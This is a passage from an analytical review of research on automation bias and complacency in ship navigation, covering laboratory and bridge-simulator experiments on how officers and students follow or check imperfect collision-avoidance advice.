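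Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The briefing helped the third group but did not eliminate the bias, since they still followed over 40% of the wrong instructions. A shipping company that simply orders its officers to verify every recommendation is doing roughly what Skitka did with the second group. The order might have had a small effect that the experiment was too small to detect, but the results give little reason to think it would be enough.

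The evidence on making people answerable for their decisions is similarly mixed. Mosier and colleagues tried to make pilots more accountable, but this had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. Careful pilots may be more inclined both to feel accountable and to check, so this does not show that feeling accountable caused the checking.

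### Whether more automation makes failures worse

A manoeuvre advice system takes over more of the officer's thinking than an AI lookout system does, and this might make its failures harder to handle. Researchers call the general idea the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that their group published in 2014. (DOA stands for degree of automation.)

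For each experiment, the group ranked the systems from least to most automated and compared this order with the order of the results using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1. More automation went with better routine performance (+0.51) but worse performance when the automation failed and people had to take over (−0.34). It also went with lower perceived workload (−0.24) and poorer situation awareness (−0.29). These figures show how consistently the rankings agreed across the experiments, but not how large the losses were.

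The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that only gathered or analysed information with automation that also chose or carried out an action. The correlations were +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for taking over after a breakdown. On a ship, the equivalent distinction is between ranking collision risks and recommending a manoeuvre. However, the −0.90 is weak support for a general rule because it appears to be the average of only two experiments, both by the same three researchers. One of the two is reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012).

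These figures are also hard to apply to wrong advice. In a complete breakdown, the person knows that the automation has stopped, but the officer in the crossing encounter has a system that seems to work and recommends holding course. The meta-analysis counted missing a problem or following wrong advice as a sign of poor situation awareness, and combined these errors with questionnaire results. Of the 11 experiments with such data, four found no effect and two found that awareness improved with more automation. The evidence is therefore weakest for wrong advice, which verification is supposed to catch.

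In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning argue that the meta-analysis has little bearing on complex professional work. Only four of its 18 experiments used participants other than students, and one of those gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. Across these four and an experiment of their own, they found no sign of the predicted losses. Only one of the five experiments measured how well people took over after a breakdown, so this is limited evidence against the meta-analysis.

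The dispute came to centre on Jamieson and Skraaning's own experiment, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), which tested expert operators in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. They varied how much a computerised system helped the operators run test procedures. Operators with more automation handled failures no worse and scored higher on the study's measure of situation awareness. Wickens and colleagues objected that a valve in the plant had failed, not the computerised system. They also pointed out that the awareness measure tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt less involved when the system did more.

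The objection about the valve seems decisive for verification, because an experiment in which the advice is never wrong cannot show whether people would catch wrong advice. But rejecting this test does not provide a better one, and Wickens and colleagues accept that it is still unclear how far the effect applies to real work. The argument has continued since, partly over what should count as an automation failure.

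### Whether complacency is only a label

Some critics accept that people miss failures but deny that this shows complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that someone with several things to watch should check each one as often as the likelihood and consequences of its failure justify. They should therefore check a reliable machine less often than an unreliable one. Even a person who divided their attention perfectly would miss some failures, because some would happen while they were looking elsewhere. If an officer has 15 ships on the screen, time to check the advice on only five, and no reason to prefer any of them, they will miss a single wrong recommendation two times in three. On this view, a researcher can show complacency only by comparing how often someone checks with how often they should.

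In 2004, Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel called complacency a folk model, meaning an everyday idea that passes for a scientific explanation. They objected that it replaces one label with another, that no evidence could prove it wrong, and that people can apply it to almost anything. This can lead to circular reasoning in accident reports. After the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground in 1995, for example, an investigator could infer complacency from the officers' failure to notice the navigation error, then use complacency to explain that failure.

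Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied to this line of criticism in 2008. They mainly defended the related ideas of trust, workload and situation awareness, arguing that researchers can measure these separately from the outcome and use them to predict performance. In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey accepted much of what Moray and Inagaki had asked for by defining complacency more narrowly. Under their definition, a person is complacent only if they monitor an automated system less often than some standard requires and this observably affects performance.

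A 2008 experiment shows how to apply such a standard. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey gave 24 people a simulated process-control task and an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers worked out which readings a person would need to confirm each diagnosis, and recorded which ones the participants opened. Participants generally checked too little, and those who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked least. The evidence of complacency here is how much people checked before the outcome was known. The standard is demanding, though, because fully confirming every diagnosis may not be worthwhile.

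Skitka's first experiment also counters part of the criticism. Students without the aid caught 97% of the six events that the aid did not announce, and they tracked the target about as well as students with it, so it was possible to catch these events without neglecting the tracking. The case is even clearer for the wrong instructions, because the students could check each one against a gauge or map they knew to be accurate on the same screen.

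Dekker and Hollnagel are right that complacency cannot explain an accident if the accident is the only evidence for it. The term is still useful for a measurable shortfall in checking, as long as it does not imply a character flaw. Parasuraman and Manzey also require an observable effect on performance. That requirement is less useful at sea, because nobody could call an officer complacent until something had gone wrong, and the aim is to find the shortfall before then.

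### What to expect on a bridge

If the attention account is right, the most complacent officers will have used the same system for months without noticing an error and will regard watching traffic as the system's task. An officer who caught a wrong recommendation last week should check more. Long service at sea may not help much, since Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among experts as well as novices. Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about professional work apply here too, however. A junior officer who has just joined the ship may well check more often than a senior one who knows the system well.

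Checking is likely to decline most when officers have a lot of other work, such as on a coastal passage with frequent radio calls, position fixes and paperwork for the next port. In the 1993 experiment, the difference appeared after about 20 minutes, a small part of a four-hour watch. On a quiet watch, an officer who only has to monitor is likely to be less complacent but may become bored or sleepy.

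Systems that are consistently right and recommend what to do are the most likely to encourage complacency. Officers would watch an erratic system more closely. "Hold course" is probably the riskiest recommendation, because following it requires no action that might prompt the officer to look again. It might help to show the officer when a recommendation rests on weak data, such as an AIS position that the radar has not confirmed.

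The laboratory results could understate or overstate the problem at sea. Skitka's aid was wrong 12 times in little more than an hour, and a bridge system that failed so often would not stay in use for long. Rarer errors should make officers check less than the students did, especially after months with the same system. But officers are professionally trained and could lose their ship or their lives if they miss a collision risk, while the students were only earning course credit.

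## Laboratory experiments with imperfect collision-avoidance advice

Several research groups have tested imperfect advice on tasks much closer to navigation than watching gauges. In the longest series, Christopher Wickens, Benjamin Clegg, Rebecca Pharmer and colleagues had people steer one ship past another on a computer screen while an aid called Caskade recommended which way to turn. In the two most recent experiments, students followed more than half of the aid's wrong recommendations but also rejected about a quarter of its correct ones. Neither result quite shows the complacency of an officer who has stopped looking, because the students had only one encounter at a time to watch and no other work.

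### Steering past one ship

In the first study of the series, *Nautical Collision Avoidance*, Wickens, Williams and colleagues (2019) examined how 87 participants choosing a manoeuvre weighed safety against the rules of the road and against efficiency, meaning little delay or deviation from the route. Wickens, Fitzgerald and colleagues (2020) then tested a decision aid in two experiments, reported in *Decision Aiding for Nautical Collision Avoidance*. In one, the aid recommended whichever turn left the most room between the ships, and in the other it also took efficiency and the rules into account. Participants relied on it heavily but not totally in both. According to Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, the aid in that earlier work was right about 87% of the time and students followed 71% of its advice. When students followed the advice, the ships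 passed more than twice as far apart as when they did not.

Pharmer and colleagues also report two newer experiments, which their group first published in shorter form in 2021 and 2022. In the first, 72 psychology students took part on their own computers for about 45 minutes. Each student saw 40 encounters with another ship, which could be crossing, meeting or on a similar heading and sometimes followed a curved track. After 16 seconds, the aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. The student then had eight seconds to pause the display and choose what to do. Students could turn by 15 or 30 degrees, but could not change speed or correct the turn afterwards. They then saw a score based on passing distance, efficiency and compliance with the rules.

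Of the 40 encounters, 32 needed a turn. The aid recommended the wrong direction in four of those 32, so it was right on 87.5% of turns. The students knew that the aid was reliable but imperfect, but they did not know how often it erred.

The students followed 72% of the aid's correct turn recommendations and 68% of its wrong ones, so they were almost as likely to follow it when it was wrong. If a student who rejected a recommendation turned the other way, these averages imply about 21 good turns out of 32, while a student who followed every recommendation would have made 28.

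This explains why the researchers treat too little compliance as the main problem and look for ways to increase it. They are right that more compliance would raise the average score. But shipping companies ask officers to verify advice in order to catch errors, and a student who obeyed every time would have caught none of the four.

The experiment also cannot show how much the wrong advice misled the students, because no group worked without the aid. A student who agreed with a wrong recommendation may have been persuaded by it or may have been about to make the same turn anyway. Skitka, in her experiment with gauges and a map, could compare people who had an aid with people who did not.

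### Advice that goes against the rules

The students had learned two simplified rules, that the ship approaching from the other's left should manoeuvre and that it should pass behind the other ship. For the student's ship, this usually meant turning right. Students followed the aid 82% of the time when it correctly recommended a right turn, but only 61% of the time when it correctly recommended a left turn. Wickens and colleagues had found the same tendency to favour advice that matched the rules in 2020, when people complied with such advice even where this reduced the separation between the ships.

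Pharmer, Wickens and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Procedural Elements on Trust and Compliance*, tested whether people would accept such advice more readily if the aid itself took account of the rules. This is the first of the two experiments in the 2025 paper. The aid gave each possible turn a penalty between 0 and 1 on each of three counts and added them:

penalty = distance + efficiency + rules

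The aid then recommended the turn with the smaller total. In an invented example, a right turn scores 0.7 for distance, 0.5 for efficiency and 0 for rules, while a left turn scores 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The totals are 1.2 and 1.3, so the aid recommends turning right even though turning left would leave more room. "Correct" advice in this experiment therefore means the turn with the smaller total, which is not always the safer one.

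Students were told in advance that the aid took the rules into account. Pharmer and colleagues report that compliance with correct left-turn advice was 61%, up from 48% in the 2020 work, and compliance with wrong advice was 68%, down from 85%. If the explanation caused both changes, it led people to accept more good advice and less bad advice, as a verification procedure is meant to do.

The comparison cannot establish that, because the two sets of figures come from different students in different years, and the algorithm, instructions and incentives all changed at once. The 2025 paper is also inconsistent about the earlier left-turn figure, giving it as 63% in one place and 48% in another. It presents including the rules as new, although the 2020 paper describes its second experiment as already including them. Different sections of the 2025 paper also contradict each other on whether the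 ships passed at safer distances than before.

Working officers are legally bound by the rules and have followed them for years, so the rules probably influence them more than they did students who had just learned them. This offers some protection against bad advice, since almost any officer should look again when advised to turn to port across the bow of a crossing ship. It doesn't help in the encounter with the false AIS position, because the other ship appears to be passing safely astern, so no manoeuvre seems necessary and "hold course" looks lawful.

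### Showing how confident the aid is

If an aid can detect when its advice is likely to be wrong, it could alert the user to check those cases more carefully. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2022), in *When Transparency Fails*, tested this by displaying a confidence figure beside the recommendation. The 2025 paper gives the fuller results. Half of the 56 students who took part saw the confidence figure. The aid was right on 24 of the 32 turns (75%), and its errors occurred in the harder encounters, where turning left or right led to similar passing distances.

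| Encounters | Confidence shown | Advice actually right | Advice followed (both groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 easy | 75–80% | 100% | 80.6% |
| 11 moderate | 70–74% | 73% | 73.4% |
| 12 hard | 65–69% | 59% | 64.3% |

The figure had no detectable effect. Students who saw it followed 76.2% of correct recommendations and 60.6% of wrong ones, compared with 74.5% and 51.3% for those who did not. If the difference for wrong recommendations was real, the figure made students more likely to follow them. The evidence on wrong recommendations is weak, because the researchers' Bayes factor of 0.45 means that the data favour "no difference" over "some difference" by only about two to one.

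The display may explain this result. The aid's real accuracy varied by 41 percentage points, but the confidence figure varied by at most 15. A student who saw 66% on one encounter and 76% on the next had little reason to treat them differently, although the aid was wrong on two-fifths of encounters like the first and none like the second. The experiment is good evidence against showing this confidence figure, but weaker evidence against telling people when advice is unreliable.

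Both groups followed the aid less on hard encounters. The researchers had expected more reliance there, on the theory that people lean on help when a problem is difficult, and they suggest that the students lost trust after seeing the aid's errors. Part of the drop could have a simpler cause, since more of the advice on hard encounters was wrong and students sometimes noticed. Overall they followed 75% of correct and 57% of wrong recommendations, a clearer separation than in the first experiment. (The paper's breakdown by direction of turn implies that the figure for wrong advice was nearer 50%.)

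Students who followed a wrong recommendation passed farther from the other ship (about 57 pixels on average) than those who rejected it (about 21 pixels). The wrong turn had the worse combined score but seems often to have been the safer one, unless the paper's table has the rows reversed. The 57% figure is therefore not a good estimate of the share of dangerous advice that people would follow at sea.

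These experiments also differ from the crossing encounter because they never tested wrong advice to stay on course, which requires no action and leads the ship in the example into a collision. The aid recommended staying on course eight times in each experiment and was right every time. Students in the first experiment still rejected about a quarter of this advice, and by turning they roughly doubled the passing distance but lost some efficiency. Even to stay on course, students had to pause the display and register a choice, so they could not accept the advice by ignoring the screen.

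Trust ratings predicted behaviour only moderately. The students rated their trust in the aid at the end of each experiment. These ratings accounted for 20% of the variation in compliance in the first experiment and for 35% and 45% in the two groups of the second. Patton and Wickens (2024), in a meta-analysis cited by Pharmer and colleagues, found no significant correlation across studies.

### False alarms and missed dangers

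Two aids with the same error rate can lead their users to form different habits. In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026) had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid. They made the aid prone to false alarms in some conditions and to missing real conflicts in others. In slides from a talk, *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust*, team member Yamani (2025) gives the reliability of the imperfect aids as 70% and also compares them with a perfect aid.

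The study separates two kinds of agreement with the aid. "Compliance" means agreeing when it signals a danger, and "reliance", used more narrowly than usual, means agreeing when it signals nothing. People complied more with the aid that missed dangers than with the one that gave false alarms, but relied on it less. Earlier researchers had suspected that false alarms do more harm simply because people notice them more. Jackson and colleagues made both kinds of error equally noticeable, and the pattern remained.

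The participants behaved sensibly, because an aid that often raises false alarms but seldom misses anything is more reliable when it is silent than when it sounds an alarm. An officer whose AI lookout system keeps reporting wave crests as boats would likewise learn to dismiss its alarms quickly and to take a quiet screen as a sign that the water is clear. Trusting a quiet screen becomes a mistake when the system is silent for a new reason, such as a false AIS position. Designers who fear missing a ship will usually accept more false alarms, so officers are probably more likely to learn this habit from a bridge system than the opposite one.

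Trust fell by a similar amount whether the aid gave false alarms or missed hazards, and in Yamani's analysis it helped to explain compliance but not reliance. Asking officers whether they trust a system would therefore not distinguish those who ignore its alarms from those who assume there is no danger when no alarm sounds.

An unreliable system can also reduce people's trust in a reliable one. In a master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) found that people monitoring two drones at once trusted and used a perfectly reliable drone less when the other was unreliable. On a bridge, a lookout system that gives many false alarms might make officers slower to respond to a correct warning from the chart system. The thesis did not test ships, and the effect might be weaker on a bridge because officers know their instruments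 are separate machines.

### Showing the reasoning

A confidence figure can show users when to be careful but not what to look at. An aid can instead display its reasons, which designers call transparency. Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, tested this with 34 navigators, the only professional participants in this group of experiments. The navigators interpreted the output of an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The four versions of the display showed different amounts of information about the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

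More transparency gave the navigators better situation awareness without adding to their mental workload. Complex traffic made the task harder, but transparency offset its effect on navigators' understanding of what was going on, which is one component of situation awareness. However, when the display included the system's reasoning, navigators took longer to grasp what it had decided and was about to do, and the researchers warn developers to be careful in time-critical uses.

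Van de Merwe based the displays on how navigators work. According to his dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, he first observed and interviewed 11 navigators about how they avoid collisions, then refined the designs in workshops with five.

But the experiment measured understanding, and a navigator can understand a recommendation that is wrong. In the crossing encounter, even a full explanation would be based on the false AIS position, so the officer would still have to check the radar.

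Evidence from outside shipping suggests that seeing the reasons for advice helps people reject bad advice as well as understand it. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants chose between two uncrewed vehicles for a series of missions, with an aid that recommended the right one 75% of the time. The less transparent display showed how much weight the aid gave to each of a vehicle's capabilities, and the more transparent display also showed how the aid had made its calculations. With the more transparent display, participants were better at accepting the aid's recommendation when it was right and choosing the other vehicle when it was wrong. As in Pharmer's work, adding confidence information did not help.

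The gain in accuracy is modest. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (2025), from the University of Western Australia, planned its first experiment around an effect of *d* = 0.43 in the same researchers' earlier studies, or a little under half a standard deviation. Participants in this kind of task can also check a fuller display of the calculation against facts on the same screen, whereas an officer often has to get those facts from another instrument.

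The wider literature also reports mostly benefits, but the measures need careful interpretation. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's review of 17 articles, notes that people accept automation more readily and respond to its proposals faster when it processes information as they do. A meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues (2023) found that transparency made people depend on automation more. Faster acceptance is an improvement when the advice is right, but a familiar line of reasoning might also make wrong advice more convincing.

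### Wrong advice under water

Submarine crews have to identify ships from poor images and noisy signals, and researchers have turned parts of this work into laboratory tasks. In *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, 98 students at the University of Western Australia looked at 96 pictures of ships through a simulated periscope. An aid advised them whether each ship was a warship or a merchant ship and which way it was heading. The aid was right on half the pictures, but its errors followed a pattern.

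| Condition | Aid's advice right |
|---|---|
| Clear visibility | 100% |
| Haze | 50% |
| Fog | 0% |
| Near range | 67% |
| Far range | 33% |

The researchers chose this pattern to imitate how image recognition fails in practice. As the title indicates, meaningful communication helped people match their trust to the aid's accuracy, but making the aid superficially more human did not.

The pattern matters for AI lookout systems because the camera and the officer's eyes are likely to fail together. In clear weather, the system's reports are probably right and the officer can confirm them by eye. Fog makes the reports more likely to be wrong and also prevents the officer from checking them by eye, so the officer needs radar. An overall accuracy figure does not show that the system becomes less reliable just when it is harder to check, and neither does experience gained mostly on clear days.

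Some kinds of advice are easier to check than others. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025), people searched sonar scans of the seabed for three types of target. The scans came from practice missions, with artificial targets added. Someone who doubts an automatic cue in a task like this can examine the object, whereas a student who doubted a turn Caskade recommended had to predict where two moving ships would be. On a bridge, a lookout system's detections are more like the sonar cues, and manoeuvre advice is more like Caskade's recommendations.

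### What a desk can and cannot reproduce

These experiments give researchers control they could not have on a working bridge. The researchers know the better turn in every encounter, can show every participant the same encounters, and can change one thing at a time. In Pharmer's experiment, half the students saw a confidence figure and half did not, and the task was otherwise the same. Each student also received wrong advice several times, so the researchers could compare how the same person responded to good and bad advice, which they could not do with an officer's single mistake on one watch.

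That control comes from leaving out most of the watch. Pharmer's students met a new encounter about every 67 seconds. They never had to notice that another ship was there, or stay alert through an hour in which nothing came near. They also had no radio to answer or position to fix, and without competing work, the shift of attention that Parasuraman and Manzey describe had little chance to develop. The students' errors are better evidence of how hard it is to judge advice in eight seconds than of how often people neglect to judge it. If the officer in the crossing encounter looks, they could easily judge the advice in the 20 minutes they have.

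*Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, which had participants pick out a hostile ship among several moving ones, makes the related criticism that most transparency research concerns a single decision from a fixed set of evidence, whereas a threat at sea reveals itself gradually. For example, a ship's bearing becomes suspicious only when a second bearing matches the first.

The ship-steering experiments also gave people no independent source to consult, so they did not measure whether people would consult one. Pharmer's students saw an accurate display, from which the aid sometimes drew the wrong conclusion. When an AIS position is false, the display itself is wrong, and only another source, such as the radar or the compass, would reveal the error.

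It is harder to say how professional responsibility would change the results. Officers have far more to lose than students, which should make them more careful, but they might also feel safer following a system their company has approved than overriding it and having to explain why. Pharmer and colleagues acknowledge that experts may use such an aid differently, and that avoiding a single opposing ship is much simpler than navigating crowded water.

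### How often the aid is wrong

The experiments probably differ most from service at sea in their error rates. The table applies each experiment's rate to an officer who receives 20 recommendations a day. The last row assumes one error in 1,000 recommendations, because no experiment here provides a measured rate for a system at sea.

| Aid | Right | Wrong recommendations a day |
|---|---|---|
| Caskade, first experiment of 2025 paper | 87.5% | 2.5 |
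| Caskade, second experiment | 75% | 5 |
| Uncrewed-vehicle aid | 75% | 5 |
| Drone aid | 70% | 6 |
| Periscope aid | 50% | 10 |
| Assumed bridge system | 99.9% | 0.02, or one in 50 days |

A bridge system that failed this often would not stay in use, and neither would Skitka's aid. Yamani describes error rates of about 30% in earlier experiments in his own field as unrealistically high.

The experiments use high error rates because rarer errors would take too long to appear. At Pharmer's pace of 40 encounters in 45 minutes, a participant would need nearly 19 hours to meet an error that occurs once in 1,000 encounters. But frequent errors change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. Students who see the aid fail every few minutes, and get a score after each encounter, have good reason to stay suspicious. This alone suggests that officers with a much more reliable system would follow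 a larger share of its wrong advice than the 57% or 68% in these experiments. However, the 2020 figure of 85% came from an aid that was no more reliable than the one in the later experiment, so the error rate is not the only influence.

Researchers can get closer to service conditions by letting the aid work faultlessly for a long time and then fail once. Yamani's group has planned an experiment along these lines, on whether people who monitor a highly reliable system remain ready to intervene. However, a single failure gives only one yes-or-no result per participant. If 60% of 72 participants followed the wrong advice, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to tell whether most people miss a rare error, but comparing two displays or procedures would require several times as many participants.

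## Bridge simulator experiments with officers and cadets

A full-mission simulator is a replica bridge with a projected outside view and working instruments. It includes much of what a desk experiment leaves out, such as a radar, a chart display and a compass to consult, paperwork to finish, and long spells in which nothing happens. In two experiments at Newcastle University, officers and cadets kept watch on a simulated bridge while the ship slowly turned off course and the heading display wrongly showed it holding course. In 77 of 110 watches, the person in charge never reacted.

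This is fairly direct evidence that people on a bridge can overlook a failure they could have found. However, the fault was in a compass, and the researchers who gave navigators manoeuvre advice or showed them other ships' planned routes did not plant errors in that information.

### A compass fault that the displays hid

*Investigation on the impact of human-automation interaction in maritime operations* (Pazouki, Forbes and colleagues, 2018) began this line of work by testing whether deck cadets recognised an emergency developing from an autopilot failure. *An Analytical Assessment of the Situational Awareness of Seafarers* (Chan, Pazouki and Norman, 2020) then tested 14 junior officers and 36 cadets at various stages of training. Each took charge of a simulated bulk carrier for three 20-minute exercises, with quizzes and a logbook to complete in place of the usual paperwork. The ship left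 its course in two of the exercises, and the only events in the other were fire-alarm tests.

One cause was the gyrocompass, which measures the ship's heading and passes it to the autopilot, the radar and the heading display. Nine minutes into the exercise, its reading began to drift by 3 degrees a minute. The autopilot steered to cancel the drift, so the ship turned while the display stayed at 000, or due north. The heading shown on instruments fed by this gyrocompass could not reveal the fault, but the magnetic compass clicked as the ship turned, the clouds moved across the windows, and nearby ships shifted on the radar. The bridge also had a second gyrocompass that worked. An alarm sounded almost seven minutes after the drift began, when the ship was 20 degrees off course.

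The other cause was the rudder, which moved 7.5 degrees to starboard. The turn indicator froze, but the gyrocompass still worked, so the radar showed that the ship was turning.

The Newcastle researchers repeated the compass fault in *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025) with 30 qualified officers and 30 cadets who had each spent at least a year at sea. The exercise lasted 30 minutes. The compass drifted more slowly than before, at 1 degree a minute, and other alarms sounded every five minutes to imitate a real bridge. The alarm for the fault sounded 12.5 minutes after the drift began.

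| | Rudder fault, 2020 | Compass fault, 2020 | Compass fault, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Reacted before the alarm | 26 | 8 | 9 |
| Reacted after the alarm | 19 | 7 | 9 |
| Never reacted | 5 | 35 | 42 |

When the alarm sounded for the rudder fault, 24 people had not yet reacted, and 19 of them then did. When it sounded for the compass fault, 42 people had not yet reacted in 2020 and 51 had not in 2025, and each time only about one in six of them responded to the alarm.

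A likely reason is that people compared the alarm with the heading display. After the rudder fault, anyone who looked at the radar could see the ship turning. After the compass fault, anyone who looked at the heading display saw a ship exactly on course and might reasonably have concluded that the alarm was false. The researchers watched by camera but had no eye trackers, so they could not tell which instruments people looked at. If this explanation is right, some people failed because they checked the alarm against the faulty instrument. An officer could make the same mistake in the crossing encounter by comparing the software's advice with the AIS symbol on the chart display, since both use the false position.

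The two faults differed in more than the hidden heading. The rudder fault turned the ship faster, which set off the alarm in under four minutes and made the turn easier to see. The rudder exercise also took place at night with one other ship nearby, while the compass exercise took place in daylight with three. In 2025, the routine alarms may have taught people to ignore alarms in general.

The participants who noticed the compass fault were slow to react. In the 2020 experiment, the quickest reaction came after 213 seconds, when the ship was nearly 11 degrees off course, and the slowest came after 553 seconds. In the 2025 experiment, reactions took 399 to 1,005 seconds, when the ship was roughly 7 to 17 degrees off course. In both experiments 30% of participants reacted, but the 2025 group had more time to notice a smaller deviation, so the tests were not equally difficult.

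### Who noticed, and what they did next

All 14 officers in the 2020 experiment reacted to the rudder fault, but only seven of them reacted to the compass fault, compared with eight of the 36 cadets. Experience may help, although with so few officers a gap of this size could be due to chance. The officers' compass result alone is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The fastest person to react was a second officer who had recently taken a course on navigation equipment, which suggests that training may help, but this is only one case.

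The Newcastle group later published a separate analysis of 14 officers and 14 cadets in their final phase of training. Of these 28 people, 12 reacted to the compass fault. The 50 people in the 2020 paper include the same numbers at these ranks, and the same number of them reacted to the fault. The two papers almost certainly describe the same 28 people, so it would be a mistake to count the later analysis as further evidence.

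Nine of the 12 participants who reacted had done the fire-alarm exercise first, which may have made them more alert, though participants seem to have chosen the order themselves. Once an oncoming ship had passed safely, most participants turned to their paperwork and only glanced at the radar. Of those who completed more than half of the paperwork, one reacted, and only after the alarm. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's view that competing work draws attention away from a reliable system. In 2025, however, the people who did the most and the least paperwork both missed the drift.

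People who noticed the turn did not always find its cause. Those who reacted in 2020 commonly took the wheel, brought the ship back to its course and then switched the autopilot on again. Because the autopilot was still following the faulty compass, the ship would have started to turn again.

In the 2025 experiment, 21 of the 60 participants recorded a fault in the logbook and 18 called the master. Only eight switched the autopilot to the working compass, and only three went on to request a test of the steering gear, which the researchers required for a full diagnosis. Calling the master is a sensible response and might have been enough on a real ship. But an officer who senses that something is wrong can evidently keep using the faulty source, and counting only detections would miss this.

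### A five-minute video

The 2025 experiment was designed mainly to compare two kinds of training. Just before the exercise, half the participants watched a five-minute video about situation awareness, automation bias and complacency. The other half watched one about the technology of autopilots, ECDIS and radar. Fifteen of the 30 people who watched the first video noticed the fault, compared with three of the 30 who watched the second.

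The difference is large and statistically significant, but its cause is unclear. A video about complacency, shown minutes before the test, comes close to telling participants what the researchers are looking for. There was also no group without a video. In 2020, 12 of the 28 officers and final-phase cadets noticed a compass fault without any such training, a rate close to the behavioural group's. The fault was different, so the comparison is rough, but the technical video may have made people less watchful, perhaps by reassuring them about the equipment.

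The researchers conclude that training mattered more than rank. This is difficult to check because some of their results by rank do not agree with the totals. For example, they report that 40% of the successful officers in the technical group reacted before the alarm, but that group had only three successes, including cadets.

Skitka's briefing about automation errors did not reduce the number of unannounced events that her students missed. The compass fault was an unannounced event until the alarm sounded, so the Newcastle result is more encouraging than hers. It is unknown whether the effect of the training would last until an officer's next watch, and the Newcastle researchers recommend testing people an hour, a day or a week afterward.

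The questionnaire answers were a poor guide to who had noticed the fault. People who missed it scored slightly, but not significantly, higher on a test of situation awareness than those who noticed it. Those who noticed it expressed less trust in the automated systems they had trained on, but were more inclined to say they would trust automation more when tired. A company that surveyed its officers with similar questions would learn little about who would catch a fault.

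### Whether this was complacency

The researchers see signs of complacency and automation bias in these results, but an officer who missed a fault may still have checked often enough. In the 2020 exercise, missing the gyrocompass drift before the alarm is weak evidence of complacency because the fault lasted just 11 minutes. An officer who compared the two gyrocompasses every half hour might satisfy the STCW rule on checking the ship's course and still miss the drift before the exercise ended.

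Missing it after the alarm is harder to excuse. The alarm gave a specific reason to check, and comparing the two gyrocompasses on the bridge would have taken a few seconds. Even so, the failure might reflect poor training about which instruments share a source more than a lack of care. The remedy would then be to teach officers where each display gets its data. A good technical course should cover roughly this, although a five-minute technical video did not help here.

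### What people stop noticing on autopilot

*How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?* (Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues, 2023) compared automated with manual steering, which the Newcastle experiments did not do. The participants were 16 university students with no nautical licence. After some training, each student navigated a small cargo ship along two routes through the Isefjord in Denmark, once with a joystick and once on autopilot. The equipment was simpler than a full-mission simulator, with a large screen in front of a mock-up bridge and a tablet in place of ECDIS.

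Half of the students also had a high workload, in which they had to respond to frequent sound signals, for example by turning their view or memorising a four-digit number. At three points on each route, the researchers paused and hid the simulation and asked the students questions about the situation. This method measures what people know at that moment, which is generally more informative than asking them afterwards how aware they felt.

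Autopilot and high workload each reduced the students' scores, and the two effects added together, so scores were lowest when busy students used the autopilot. The experiment gave no sign that automation helped busy students by freeing up their attention for other tasks.

The largest drop was in projection, the ability to anticipate what will happen next. The researchers contrast this with accident reports, which mostly identify failures of perception, and suggest that people can more easily tell an investigator what they did not see than what they did not anticipate. However, the researchers measured projection with only two questions, about how far away the next waypoint was and how the ship would change course there. Someone steering by hand needs to know both, but someone using autopilot does not unless it fails. Neither question tested whether the students could anticipate a collision.

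A question about traffic is more relevant to a lookout. Students using autopilot were worse at saying how many vessels were within half a nautical mile, even though the tablet marked those vessels in bright red. They were better at describing buildings on the shore. This suggests that they had spare attention and used some of it to look at the scenery, but the evidence is weak because the vessel result was one of many comparisons in a small group.

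The autopilot never failed, so this experiment does not show whether the students would have caught an error. Müller-Plath and colleagues argue that using students should not matter much, because they found no systematic differences between students and professionals in earlier work. The gap between officers and cadets at Newcastle, though uncertain, is a reason to be careful about that argument.

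### Seeing where other ships plan to go

Advice and extra information can change what officers do even when no instrument has failed. *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?* (Aylward, Weber and colleagues, 2020) tested a function that displays other ships' planned routes on the ECDIS screen. Each ship broadcasts its next seven waypoints by AIS, and the software can use these routes and the ships' speeds to predict where two ships will meet. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, worried that officers would start to rely on the chart display alone to avoid collisions.

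The researchers recruited 24 experienced navigators, half at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and half at Solent University in England. In each run, three navigators each took charge of a ship in the same traffic, in good weather, for about half an hour. For each of the six scenarios, 12 navigators had the shared routes and the other 12 did not, which gave 24 runs in each condition.

| Result | Without shared routes | With shared routes |
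|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the other ship when acting | 3.6 nautical miles | 4.1 nautical miles |
| Average closest point of approach after acting | 0.9 nautical miles | 1.1 nautical miles |
| Breaches of the COLREGs | 2 | 11 |

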